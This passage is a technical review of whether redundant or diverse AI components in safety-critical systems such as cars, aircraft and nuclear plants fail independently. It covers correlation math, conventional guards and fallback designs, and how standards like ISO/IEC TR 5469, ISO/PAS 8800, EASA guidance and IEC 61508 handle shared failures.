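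*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, by Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), tests the argument mathematically and with small experiments. They agree that direct testing is impractical. They estimate from German road deaths that showing a perception system to be safer than a human driver would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled camera frames and cost over €1 trillion. Using two independent networks would reduce the requirement about 28,000-fold, to roughly 52 million frames.

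They then drop the assumption of independence. Let ρ be the correlation between the two networks' failures, which is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if the networks always fail together. For small p, the joint failure rate is approximately:

ρp + p²

The first term dominates unless ρ is about as small as p. A correlation of only 0.01 reduces the saving from 28,000-fold to about 100-fold. In the example of two channels that each fail once in 20,000 hours, the same correlation raises the joint failure rate from once in 400 million hours to about once in 2 million, which corresponds to a c of about 200. If ρ stays the same while the channels improve, c keeps growing, so engineers cannot assume that a c measured on an early version will hold for a better one.

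Gottschalk and colleagues also calculate that proving the correlation low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. To be 95% confident that the second channel shares no more than 1% of the first channel's failures, engineers would need to observe about 300 failures of the first channel, none of them shared by the second. At the example's rate of one failure per 20,000 hours, that would take 6 million hours. Confirming full independence with the same confidence would take about 1.2 billion hours, the same as directly testing a claim of one joint failure in 400 million hours. The promised saving in random test driving therefore depends on assuming independence. Mobileye gives no measured joint failure rate for its channels in any of these accounts.

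Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks on handwritten letters and on small colour photographs. When both networks learned from the same data, the correlation between their failures was about 0.71 for letters and 0.74 for photographs. Separate training data lowered it to about 0.58 and 0.65, while varying the network designs and starting weights had almost no effect. They also penalised the networks during training for making the same mistakes. A strong penalty brought the correlation for letters below 0.3 but reduced the networks' average accuracy from 91% to about 72%.

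Giving each network a different view of the object worked better. Five networks each processed three-dimensional digits viewed from a different angle, and the average correlation between their failures was about 0.25. This would still reduce the test data needed by at most a factor of ten.

These were toy tasks, and the researchers say the results do not apply directly to cameras, lidar and radar. The networks misclassified roughly a tenth of the letters and a quarter of the rotated digits, whereas a car's sensor channel must fail far less often. Littlewood found little hard evidence on whether the shared portion of failures grows or shrinks as components improve. The experiments therefore do not show that Mobileye's channels have a correlation of 0.25, but the objection about proof applies whatever the true correlation is.

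*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues that engineers should count only sensing failures that would stop the car from following a verifiable safety model. This is sensible, since missing a distant parked car may not matter. Counting this way leaves fewer relevant failures in each channel, but engineers must still find out how many of those failures the channels share.

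### What redundancy can achieve without independence

Supporters can also claim, more modestly, that redundancy can be worthwhile even if failures are far from independent. Eckhardt and Lee illustrated this with a hypothetical population of programs in which no version fails on about 99% of inputs, and the hardest inputs defeat 10% of versions. A majority vote among five versions reduced failures about 100-fold. If the versions had failed independently, the reduction would have been more than 100,000-fold. The system needed 17 versions instead of five to get below one failure in a billion.

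Doran and Reif (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, measured a similar but smaller benefit with trained networks. They gave two differently designed networks 10,000 images of handwritten digits and accepted an answer only if both networks agreed. One network was wrong on 1.60% of the images and the other on 0.42%. The two agreed on a wrong digit for 0.19% of the images, less than half the error rate of the better network.

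Their figures also imply that both networks were wrong on 0.25% of the images, about 37 times the rate expected if their failures were independent. In roughly a quarter of those cases, the networks gave different wrong answers, so the comparison detected the failure. However, the pair gave no decision on 1.58% of the images, and the better network alone would have been right on most of these. Using the pair is therefore worthwhile if the system can safely stop or ask a person for help, but not if it must always act.

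The benefit also depends on how the adjudicator combines the outputs. In Gottschalk and colleagues' experiment with different viewing angles, the ordinarily trained networks were individually right on 70% to 82% of the digits, and at least one of the five was right on 97%. But choosing a single answer by adding up their confidence scores gave the right digit only 89% of the time, because the adjudicator could not always identify which network was right. A car that brakes whenever any element reports an obstacle needs only one element to detect it, but the car will also brake for every element's false alarms.

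Individual elements must also be more reliable than the independence assumption suggests. Littlewood cites a calculation by Bourne, Edwards and colleagues for a two-out-of-three hardware system that may fail at most once in 1,000 demands. Each component could fail up to 18 times in 1,000 demands if failures were independent, but only about 5 times with realistic shared failures.

Finally, the money and data for a second element could go into improving the first. Doran and Reif trained two copies of one network design on separate halves of a 60,000-image training set and added up their scores. The pair was right on 99.57% of the test images, while a single network trained on the whole set was right on 99.58%. Two other versions of the design gave similar results. Splitting the data did not improve accuracy, so a second element needs to offer other benefits, such as revealing errors through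 disagreement or continuing to work when the first one's sensor fails.

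## The view that simple conventional components should guard the AI

Engineers who doubt that AI elements will fail independently can add a different kind of component, a guard that checks what the AI does and intervenes when the result would be dangerous. Ideally, the guard contains no trained model and is simple enough to specify and verify completely. Bloomfield and Rushby argue for this design in detail in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, last revised June 2025).

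### Why testing the AI is not enough

Bloomfield and Rushby begin with the requirement that a catastrophic failure in an aircraft must happen no more than about once in a billion hours. If a system has run for n hours without failing and nobody knows anything else about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours is only about 50%. Showing through testing alone that a system meets the requirement would therefore take about 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once.

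Aircraft software can still meet the target because its engineers understand the design. If their analysis makes them 95% confident that the software has no faults, n hours without a failure support a forecast of about 10n more. For a new fleet that will fly 100,000 hours in its first year, 10,000 hours of testing are enough to begin service, and each year without a failure then supports the forecast for the next.

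A neural network does not provide this initial confidence. Its developers adjust millions or billions of weights until it performs well on examples, and they cannot explain how it works in enough detail to show that a safety property holds for every input. In 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby noted progress in linking learned concepts to clusters of artificial neurons, but judged it some way short of what assurance requires. They would treat AI much as safety engineers already treat bought-in software of uncertain quality, which a system may use as long as the system's safety does not depend on that software. They also see some merit in trying to make the AI itself trustworthy, and expect most real systems to combine the two approaches.

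### How a guard works

A guard checks a property in the system's current situation. It can check whether an aircraft is inside its permitted airspace using only the aircraft's position and a map, whereas engineers would have to consider every situation an AI pilot could meet to prove that it will never leave that airspace.

This check, called a geofence, limits what the AI's outputs can do. A conventional navigation system calculates the aircraft's position, and the guard compares it with the boundary. If the aircraft crosses the boundary, a conventional guidance system overrides the AI and steers back. The boundary needs a safety margin because an aircraft cannot turn instantly, but the guard does not restrict how the AI flies inside the boundary. The guard uses no trained model, so it still works if every AI element on board fails in the same way.

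Other guards switch control to a fallback controller. Nuclear plants have long used this arrangement, with conventional software throughout. An operational system runs the plant efficiently, and a limitation system intervenes if conditions approach the limits of a safe range. If conditions leave that range, a separate shutdown system stops the reactor. The safety claim depends on the shutdown system. The other two reduce how often it has to act, because an emergency shutdown is disruptive and expensive.

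Bloomfield and Rushby propose a similar arrangement for cars. Suppose the main AI identifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The conventional emergency brake cannot identify the object, so it would stop the car abruptly. A second AI element that only detects obstacles could avoid the abrupt stop by changing lanes earlier. If both AI elements fail, the emergency brake is still there to stop the car.

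### The nuclear regulators' paper

*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), gives similar advice. It states that engineers cannot yet calculate how likely an AI component is to fail, which makes it hard to trust the component with a safety function. The system's integrity may therefore have to come from its architecture. For example, conventional systems could limit the AI's inputs and outputs. If every output within the limits is safe, an unexpected AI failure should do no harm.

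The regulators also recommend technology that is as simple as possible, so that engineers can analyse how it fails. They suggest that in many applications it may be effective to use the simplest possible technology alongside the AI to stop unknown failures from causing harm. They warn that AI systems used across several reactor facilities could suffer a common-cause failure. For instance, if six plants relied on one model to plan maintenance, it could miss the same type of worn valve at all six.

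AI can also undermine a guard indirectly by making it act more often. In the regulators' example, an AI system recommends less maintenance on a plant's turbine. The turbine then trips more often without good reason, and each trip can force the reactor to shut down. The reactor's protection system must therefore act more often, even if the AI never touches it. If it fails once in 10,000 demands, ten times as many demands a year mean ten times as many failures.

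The paper says that it does not set requirements or give guidance, and that any future rules would go through each regulator's usual process. It also accepts that in some uses conventional technology may be unable to prevent the consequences of an AI failure.

### Pairing a complex channel with a simple one

In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) give a mathematical reason for making the second element very simple. Their work grew out of the difficulty of assessing the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it has no faults, and was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and does much less, so it could plausibly have no design faults.

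Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a random demand. Let p_B be the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. Therefore:

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect)

The right-hand side is usually too high, because it assumes that an imperfect B fails every time A does. By the ordinary rule for joint probabilities, it equals:

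P(A fails, given that B is imperfect) × P(B is imperfect)

Whether B has a flaw is a fixed fact about B and does not vary from one demand to the next. Once p_A is known, learning that B has a flaw does not change the chance that A will fail on this demand. The first factor is therefore just p_A, which gives:

P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B

The product rule fails for two ordinary channels because a difficult input makes both more likely to fail. Whether a channel has a flaw does not depend on the input, so engineers can multiply the probability that one channel fails by the probability that the other has a flaw, without knowing how the channels' failures overlap.

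The result depends on several assumptions:

- Either channel can make the system safe without the other, and they share almost no equipment.
- "Perfect" means that B never fails in a way that matters for safety. A proof that B meets its written specification is not enough if the specification is wrong.
- The demands used to estimate p_A are representative of those in real operation.
- Engineers account for hardware faults separately.

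In practice, assessors have to estimate p_A and p_B, and one mistake can affect both estimates. If the engineers misunderstood what the reactor needs, for example, both channels may be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C that some common fault defeats both channels:

C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B

In their example, C is 1 in 100,000, A fails once in 1,000 demands, and B has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect:

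0.00001 + 0.99999 × 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00002

The system therefore fails at most about once in 50,000 demands, whereas two elements that each failed once in 1,000 demands, with a beta factor of 10%, failed together about once in 10,000. C limits further improvement. If p_A and p_B were both 1 in 10,000, their product would be 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be about 1 in 100,000. Britain's civil nuclear sector has a recommended limit of 1 in 100,000 for claims about common-cause faults, so assessors there could hardly claim a lower figure.

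In this bound, p_B describes uncertainty about the guard's design. Leaving C aside, the example gives a 99% chance that B is perfect and the system never fails, and a 1% chance that B has a flaw, in which case the system could fail as often as once in 1,000 demands. Every copy of the guard would have the same flaw, so installing it in thousands of cars does not spread the risk.

If channel A is an AI element, p_A is harder to defend than p_B. Littlewood and Rushby think random testing can support values down to about 1 in 10,000 if the tests match real operation, but AI elements often meet conditions that the tests did not include. The most cautious assessor would set p_A to 1, which assumes the AI always fails. The bound then becomes p_B, or 1 in 100, which is far too weak for most safety functions.

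Testing the guard can improve that figure. Suppose tests show that B, even if it is imperfect, fails at most once in 1,000 demands. Its overall failure probability is then at most 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000. This bound requires no claim about the AI, but it does assume that the tests resemble the cases in which the AI will need the guard.

### Guards that rely on the AI's perception

A guard needs information about the outside world. An aircraft's position is easy to obtain without AI, but the positions of everyone on a busy street are not. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore separate the check on an action from the information about the surroundings that the check uses. Conventional software can reliably calculate whether a planned manoeuvre leaves enough braking distance to a pedestrian. But if it relies on the AI to detect the pedestrian and the AI fails to do so, the software will approve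 the manoeuvre.

They apply this criticism to some well-known proposals, including Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, rules for keeping a self-driving car out of dangerous situations. The table gives their assessment of several designs. An "action guard" checks the AI's planned actions, and a "backup" is a separate conventional system such as emergency braking.

| Guard | Source of its picture of the surroundings | Can engineers assure the system? |
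|---|---|---|
| Action guard | The AI's own perception | No |
| Action guard | Diverse AI perception elements that build one shared picture | Weakly |
| Backup | Its own conventional processing | Yes, but it may intervene crudely |
| Action guard and backup | AI perception for the action guard, conventional processing for the backup | Yes, and the backup acts less often |

Diverse perception gets only a weak rating because Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to show that the elements fail independently. They mention an accident in San Francisco in which a human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw the victim under a self-driving taxi, which dragged the victim several yards. They doubt any test set would have included this situation, and two separately trained networks could easily both misjudge it. They still want diverse AI elements, but only to reduce the demands on the backup.

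Sharing even a few sensors can remove most of a guard's benefit. Under Littlewood and Rushby's approach, the bound on a monitored system's failure rate is the AI's failure rate multiplied by the probability that the monitor is imperfect, plus the failure rate of the shared equipment. Suppose the AI fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect. If they share nothing, the system fails at most once in a million hours. If a shared camera causes 5% of the AI's failures, the bound rises to about once in 20,000 hours. Simplifying the monitor's software would barely help, because the camera causes almost all the remaining risk.

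Supporters reply that a guard can have its own sensors and a much simpler task. A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows why this could matter. An Uber test car's sensors detected a woman walking her bicycle across the road 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept switching her classification between vehicle, bicycle and other categories, so it never established where she was heading. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) reports that Volvo had fitted the car with automatic braking, but this had been disabled in favour of Uber's own system, which braked only a fraction of a second before the collision. A guard that reacted to any solid object in the car's path would not have needed to classify her. This does not establish that Volvo's system would have saved her, but disabling it removed a separate chance to stop.

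### Tasks without a simple specification

Verifying a guard requires a precise statement of what it should do. Such a statement is easy to write for "stay below this pressure" but not for "avoid pedestrians". The National Academies point out that it is unclear how to formally specify even that an image contains a car. If a guard must recognise pedestrians, it will probably need a trained model too, which would have the same difficulties as the AI it guards.

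One way around this is to choose a simpler property. A guard could prevent the car from hitting any solid object, whether or not it is a person. Bloomfield and Rushby describe an argument that the cause of an emergency hardly matters in the last second, because the car can only brake or swerve. Such a guard works for obstacles directly ahead but leaves many other hazards. They cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which automatic emergency braking helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but did nothing against sideways collisions at intersections. San Francisco has also reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency responders, and a collision detector would not prevent these.

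A guard for a language model works best when a conventional tool can check the output. If the model writes a program or a schedule, a verification tool can test it against stated requirements regardless of how the model produced it, though somebody still has to state the right requirements. No comparable tool can reliably judge a strategy for a real-world situation.

A guard can also work as designed but check the wrong property. On American Airlines Flight 903 in May 1997, a monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as impossible, and therefore as a sign that one of the aircraft's data links had failed. The Airbus A300 was stalling and really was rolling that fast. The monitor's alarm triggered an automatic reset, which blanked the cockpit displays while the pilots were trying to recover. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that the monitor worked as designed but used a poor indicator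 of the fault it was meant to detect, so a more thorough proof of the software would not have helped.

### False alarms and lost performance

A guard that can act alone can also act when there is no danger. Suppose a car meets a real emergency once in 10,000 hours, and its guard brakes needlessly once in 1,000 hours. Ten of every eleven emergency stops are then false alarms, and each could cause a rear-end collision. The main AI also has to avoid safe manoeuvres that might trigger the guard, so the car may drive more slowly or hesitate at junctions. If the guard's limits are tight enough, the AI may offer little that a conventional system could not.

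Designers may try to prevent false alarms by making the guard harder to trigger, which creates new risks. In February 2005, two engines stopped on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The fuel control computer in charge could not send its commands to the pumps. A separate device monitored fuel levels, but the warning system ignored its alarm unless both fuel control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably added this condition to prevent false alarms. The condition made the guard depend on the computers it was supposed to back up. Littlewood and Rushby would have monitored the distribution of fuel between the tanks instead, which could have raised an alarm much earlier and seems unlikely to cause many false ones.

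Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest using several guards, each for a narrow set of conditions. They call each set a micro-ODD, after "operational design domain", the conditions in which a system is meant to work. In slow traffic, a forward-looking radar could trigger emergency braking. On a motorway, a camera system without AI could look further ahead and slow the car more gently. Specialised guards should cause fewer false alarms, but another component must choose the right guard for the conditions. The National Academies warn that a detector of operating conditions may itself use machine learning and make mistakes. Bloomfield and Rushby think this task may be simple enough to do without AI, or with AI that engineers can credibly trust. They call for engineers to build and evaluate such systems but report no test results of their own.

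Sometimes it is better to simplify the system's task. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an autonomous shuttle bus, which needs sophisticated AI perception if it shares the road with cars and pedestrians, but not if it runs on its own isolated track. A conventional guard would be easy to build for a bus on such a track, but the operator would have to pay for the track, and the bus could run only where the track had been built.

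## The view that dependence must be assessed in each system

Some engineers doubt that any type of design deserves trust in general. Before giving redundancy credit, they would find out how far the elements of a particular system share failures and what harm those failures would do in that system. They differ from supporters of diversity, who trust elements that differ enough, and from supporters of guards, who trust components simple enough to verify. Standards bodies and aviation regulators have moved towards assessing each system, but their documents leave much of the method unspecified.

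### Why a label or a score is not enough

A label such as "camera plus lidar" describes the elements but not the conditions they work in, and dependence is a matter of both. Suppose a camera network and a lidar network each miss one obstacle in 1,000 in clear weather and one in ten in heavy snow. Within either kind of weather, their failures are independent. Now put the same pair into two cities:

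| | Heavy snow in 0.1% of driving | Heavy snow in 10% of driving |
|---|---|---|
| Each network misses | 1 in 910 | 1 in 92 |
| Both networks miss | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Share of one network's misses that the other shares | 1% | 9% |

The networks do not change between the columns. A team that measured a beta factor of 1% in the first city and used it in the second would expect both networks to miss together about once in 4,400 cases, but the real rate is once in 1,000.

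The harm from a shared failure also depends on the system. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, gives the example of a network that must detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one stands within 80 metres on the car's planned path. A network that misses scattered frames could meet this requirement, and the car would still detect every sign in plenty of time. A network that misses one sign in twenty in every frame could also meet it, but the car would drive through the junctions with those signs without stopping.

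Repeated looks at the same sign are a form of redundancy, even with one camera and one network. If the network detects the sign in 95% of frames and its misses are independent, it will miss ten frames in a row about once in ten trillion attempts. But a sign half hidden by a branch looks much the same in each frame, so the real rate could be close to one in twenty. The 95% score would be the same in both cases, so an engineer has to check which frames fail together and how many detections the car needs before it brakes.

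### Redundancy in ISO/IEC TR 5469

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, gives the most general guidance on these questions and covers all industries. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted it unchanged. The report describes three designs, which engineers may use alone or in combination: a backup built without AI, a supervisor that keeps the AI's outputs within limits, and redundant AI elements with a voter.

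For redundant AI elements, TR 5469 recommends adding diversity in eight areas: development teams, labelling rules, problem formulations, training data, hardware, sensors, self-checking methods and the AI technology itself. This list is better than the five kinds of dissimilarity proposed by Delseny and colleagues, because separate labelling rules and problem formulations address mistakes that different data and sensors leave in place. TR 5469's list does not mention pretrained models, so a team could fine-tune one pretrained model on two datasets and still claim "different training data".

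TR 5469 sets no minimum score for a diverse design. It notes that engineers use many diversity metrics, and connects them with two questions: how much models trained under the same conditions differ in performance and robustness, and whether the metrics help in choosing members of a group. Neither question is about how often two elements fail on the same dangerous input. If one network fails on 1% of inputs, and another fails on those inputs and a further 1%, their failure rates differ by a factor of two, but the second network still fails every time the first does.

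If a monitor also contains AI, TR 5469 says engineers must consider "the level of independence between the monitor and the primary system" to justify the design. They should also consider which faults the monitor detects, how those faults show up during operation, how well different monitors perform, and what the system does after a detection. TR 5469 gives no minimum level of independence and no way to measure it.

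One of its examples shows why the justification matters. Engineers can train a second, simpler network on the main network's outputs and use it with labelled data to predict how much confidence an output deserves. Like any distilled model, the second network learns the main network's mistakes. The labelled data can correct this only for the kinds of mistake they contain, and only if the labels are right.

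An annex to TR 5469 comments on whether each technique in IEC 61508's software part suits AI. It describes common-cause failure analysis of diverse software as "Also appropriate for AI on system level." Working at system level is sensible because an analysis of two redundant models alone would miss the camera, power supply and update schedule they share. But the annex applies only to what TR 5469 calls Class I AI, for which engineers can show compliance with existing safety standards. TR 5469's example of a car that uses a deep network for camera perception places the network in Class II, which needs additional methods.

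For that network, TR 5469 lists diversity among the properties to establish, along with the question of "how to ensure that diversity is sufficient". It treats diversity as relevant at every stage, from collecting inputs through training to producing outputs, but its worked analysis covers only how to specify the dataset and the labelling policy. In a second example, a warehouse robot, TR 5469 assumes that the safety functions are independent. It therefore gives a reader who wants to assess two deep networks a good list of places to look, but not a complete method.

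### Independent training and proof by simulation

Two statements in TR 5469 are weaker than the rest. The first is that separately trained models in N-version programming are "unlikely to produce erroneous results for the same test cases". This prediction conflicts with Eckhardt and Lee's result that separately developed versions tend to fail together whenever some inputs are harder than others. It also conflicts with Gottschalk and colleagues' experiments, in which networks with separate training data still had failure correlations of about 0.6.

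Calling a joint failure "unlikely" also leaves out how likely the second model is to fail once the first has failed, which engineers need to know. If two models each fail on 1% of cases, they cannot both fail on more than 1%, so a joint failure is unlikely even if the second model is an exact copy of the first. But the chance that the second fails when the first does is 1% if the models are independent and 100% if they are copies. The sentence may be meant as a design goal, to train the models so that they rarely err together. That goal is reasonable, but somebody still has to check whether the training achieved it.

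The second statement is about evidence for safety arguments that rely on redundancy. TR 5469 suggests that engineers can argue analytically that the networks are free from common-cause failures, and "demonstrate through simulation the absence of common cause failures". Simulation can find such failures, but it can also miss rare ones, so it cannot demonstrate their absence. If two networks fail together about once in 10,000 demands, engineers who simulate 10,000 demands have a 37% chance of seeing no joint failure.

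More simulated runs help engineers bound the joint failure rate. If 300,000 simulated demands produce no joint failure, engineers can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 for demands drawn in the same way. But no number of runs will reveal the effect of a cause that the simulator leaves out, such as condensation inside a lens. And if the simulator draws pedestrians from the same library of figures that both teams used for training, both networks may do better in simulation than on the street.

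Parts of TR 5469 support this criticism. Its clause on statistical evaluation states that testing gives a confidence interval but no hard upper limit on the error rate, and that the result depends on the test data being similar enough to operational data. It adds that an explanation of a deep network's middle layers does not by itself justify a claim of safe behaviour, because other layers can invalidate it. This weakens the analytical half of the argument too. Simulation is still worth doing because engineers can include many more rare and dangerous events than test drivers would meet, but they must correct for the artificial frequency of those events before stating a joint failure rate.

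ISO and IEC are developing a successor, TS 22440, in three parts covering requirements, guidance and examples. BSI, the British standards body, says the project is needed because existing general safety standards do not fully cover AI in safety-critical systems. According to DIN, the German standards body, the first part will include requirements on architectures, for use alongside existing functional safety standards. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* was a committee draft, a stage well before publication, when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. It is not yet known whether the requirements will include a test for shared failures.

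### Cars and aircraft

For cars, ISO 26262-9 (*Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9*) sets requirements for analysing dependent failures, and an annex provides a framework for identifying them. The analysis matters most when engineers split a strict safety requirement between redundant elements and develop each to a lower integrity level, which is acceptable only if the elements are unlikely to fail together.

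The 2018 edition covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics and software, and "does not address the nominal performance" of a system. This is a serious gap for AI, because a network that runs exactly as its developers trained it but fails to detect a wheelchair user has not malfunctioned in the ordinary sense. An analyst could check two networks' power supplies, chips and wiring, correctly find nothing in common, and never ask whether both networks fail to detect wheelchair users. ISO has listed the standard for revision.

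ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, extends the car safety standards to the shortcomings of AI and adapts TR 5469's redundancy patterns to vehicles. It also gives the clearest official statement of the case-by-case position. It states that "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" for reaching an acceptably low risk, because applications vary widely and the technology changes quickly. It therefore focuses on principles for a "project-specific assurance argument", which explains why the AI in a particular vehicle system is safe enough, with supporting evidence.

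Hawkins requires developers at the design stage to argue that their chosen architectural and development measures work. They must also analyse the safety of the AI system's outputs and, where reasonably practicable, of its architectural elements. These requirements do not name shared failures, but a developer could hardly argue that a redundant pair works without evidence about them. In Hawkins's example, the stop-sign network starts from the weights of a network built for an autonomous truck. If a second network in the car started from the same weights, the argument would have to address that shared origin.

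The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) comes closest to requiring a measurement. Its concept paper on machine learning covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. Applicants must derive independence requirements as part of the safety assessment and later verify that the finished system meets them. Applicants who duplicate a function to improve reliability should take particular care to confirm the improvement, for example "by checking that items required to be independent have uncorrelated errors".

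This test is useful because it is based on the elements' errors rather than their descriptions. EASA does not specify how small a correlation must be to count as none, or how much data the check needs. Both matter because Gottschalk and colleagues calculated that a correlation of just 0.01 removes most of the benefit of multiplying two small failure rates.

Checking elements two at a time can also miss a problem in a larger group. Three elements might each fail once in 1,000 demands, with each pair failing together once in a million. Every pair is then uncorrelated. All three would fail together once in a billion demands if they were fully independent, but once in a million if the third failed whenever any two did, and the figures for single elements and pairs would be the same in both cases. An engineer who relies on the third element therefore has to assess all three together.

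EASA's concept paper does not allow applicants to use redundancy to lower the assurance levels of items within an AI component. An item's assurance level determines how rigorously it must be developed, and conventional aviation practice sometimes allows lower levels for redundant items that are independent. EASA also said that it would initially accept no AI component containing items at the two highest levels, because experience was limited and there were no accepted methods for some of its objectives. It intends to reconsider these limits as experience grows.

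The concept paper is guidance, not law. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that EASA opened a three-month consultation on its first regulatory proposal on AI in November 2025. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reported that by September 2026 the agency was moving towards separate requirements for each domain of aviation. In a paper for a conference of civil aviation directors, EASA said the themes of its framework, such as assurance and data management, are most useful when regulators consider them together rather than as separate checklists.

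### Why beta scores for hardware do not transfer

Part 6 of IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard, takes the opposite approach. An annex gives engineers a way to estimate a beta factor from a questionnaire, without observing a single joint failure. It asks, for example, whether the channels' cables run separately, whether the sensors use different physical principles, whether different people designed and maintain the channels, and whether similar hardware has several years of service behind it. Favourable answers earn points, and the total gives the beta factor:

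| Total points | Beta for logic units | Beta for sensors and final elements |
|---|---|---|
| 120 or more | 0.5% | 1% |
| 70 to 120 | 1% | 2% |
| 45 to 70 | 2% | 5% |
| Below 45 | 5% | 10% |

These values are for a pair in which either channel can act alone. For other arrangements, the engineer multiplies them by a factor that depends on M and N. A two-out-of-three vote, for example, has 1.5 times the beta factor of the pair. The method is quick and inexpensive, and two assessors who give the same answers get the same number.

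The annex explicitly covers hardware-related failures, and its questions reflect what makes hardware fail. Two perception networks could earn a high score for separate cabinets, separate cables and different maintenance staff even if their training data was labelled using the same annotation guide. Adding a question about annotation guides would not solve the problem, because nobody has data showing how many points it should be worth.

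The method also gives credit for time between failures. Heat or humidity that damages two channels usually damages one before the other, and a frequent diagnostic test can catch the first failure before the second occurs. The questionnaire therefore gives some measures a higher score if diagnostic tests are frequent and thorough. This reasoning does not work for two networks that process the same scene, because both can miss the same cyclist within the same fraction of a second, and neither shows a fault that a diagnostic test could detect.

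Measured results can also fall far outside the table's range. In Doran and Reif's experiment with handwritten digits, the worse network shared about 60% of the better one's failures, six times the highest value in the table. The better network shared only about 16% of the worse one's failures, so a single beta factor could not describe the pair. Sensors with different physics may share far fewer failures than these digit classifiers did.

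The questionnaire is still useful for AI systems, because the computers that run the networks can overheat or lose power like any others. An engineer can use it for those faults and assess the learned behaviour separately.

### Cost, consistency and retraining

Case-by-case assessment is expensive, and the cost rises quickly with the number of elements. Five elements form ten pairs and 26 groups of two or more. Someone has to trace where each element's data, labels and pretrained weights came from, and suppliers may refuse to disclose this. A small manufacturer might spend more on the assessment than on the second element. It might also drop the second element to avoid the work, which could leave the system less safe.

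The assessment can be narrower than these numbers suggest, since it needs to cover only the groups whose failure would defeat the system. Detecting high dependence also takes much less testing than demonstrating low dependence. If two elements share half their failures, observing ten failures of the first element will almost certainly reveal some sharing, whereas showing that they share no more than 1% takes about 300 failures. An assessor can therefore reject a highly dependent pair early and reserve extensive testing for systems whose safety claim depends on very low dependence.

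The objection holds for claims that joint failure is extremely rare, because assessing the pair takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. An assessment can still show that such a claim lacks support. The designers can then assume a much higher joint failure rate and add a guard, restrict where the system operates, or accept a weaker claim.

Another difficulty is that the assessment relies on judgement. Two competent assessors may disagree over whether a shared pretrained model is a minor similarity or a fatal one, and a developer who writes a project-specific argument has an incentive to take the favourable view. A scoring table reduces this freedom, but consistent scores can still be wrong. Two assessors can agree on a beta factor of 2% for a pair whose real figure is 40%.

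Assessors can also reduce inconsistency by adapting an example labelling policy from TR 5469, in which two people annotate each image independently and a third annotates a random 10%. If assessors judged dependence in a similar way, their rate of disagreement would show how far to trust their judgements. In Hawkins's example, people who took no part in development create the data for final verification. The same separation would make it harder for a developer to choose the cases on which two elements happen to fail separately.

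Regulators and buyers also want to compare systems, which is difficult if every manufacturer uses its own data and its own definition of failure. A joint failure rate of 1 in 10,000 on motorways cannot be compared directly with 1 in 1,000 in crowded streets. As the snow example suggests, manufacturers could partly solve this by reporting failures separately for each condition, along with the number of cases tested. Anyone could then recalculate the joint rate for a different mix of weather or roads. Manufacturers could also run their elements on a common set of test cases, provided they do not train on it.

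If a developer retrains one of five elements, the old joint failure rates no longer apply to any group that includes it, which means four of the ten pairs and 15 of the 26 groups of two or more. A company that updates its networks every month could not finish a full assessment before the next update.

Developers should decide in advance what each kind of change requires. For changes to AI, TR 5469 recommends that developers plan for foreseeable triggers, define a protocol for changing the model, and analyse the impact of each change before deciding how much to revalidate. New training images for a camera network would not affect an earlier finding that the camera and lidar have separate power supplies, but the developer would have to revisit the questions about data and labels and repeat the joint tests. EASA also expects applicants to record operational data and set thresholds for checking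 that their design assumptions still hold. If independence is one of those assumptions, the records should include cases in which two elements failed together, as well as each element's own failure rate.

These replies lead to a compromise between a universal score and a new argument for every project. All assessors would use the same list of possible shared causes, the same definition of a joint failure and the same report format, but they would take their evidence from the system being assessed. If two companies then reached different conclusions about the same pair of networks, a regulator could see whether the difference came from the roads, the adjudicator or the assessors.

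## How often AI elements fail on the same cases

Nearly all the available measurements show more shared failures than would be expected if the elements failed independently, but the excess ranges from about 20% to more than a hundredfold. Most of these measurements come from programs, language models and benchmark images, not from working safety systems.

### Programs written by people

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently. In the experiment, 27 students at universities in Virginia and California each wrote a Pascal program to the same specification and agreed not to discuss the work. The program reads simulated radar data, checks 15 mostly geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each student's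 program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests and then ran on a million random inputs. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 output values differed from those of a reference program.

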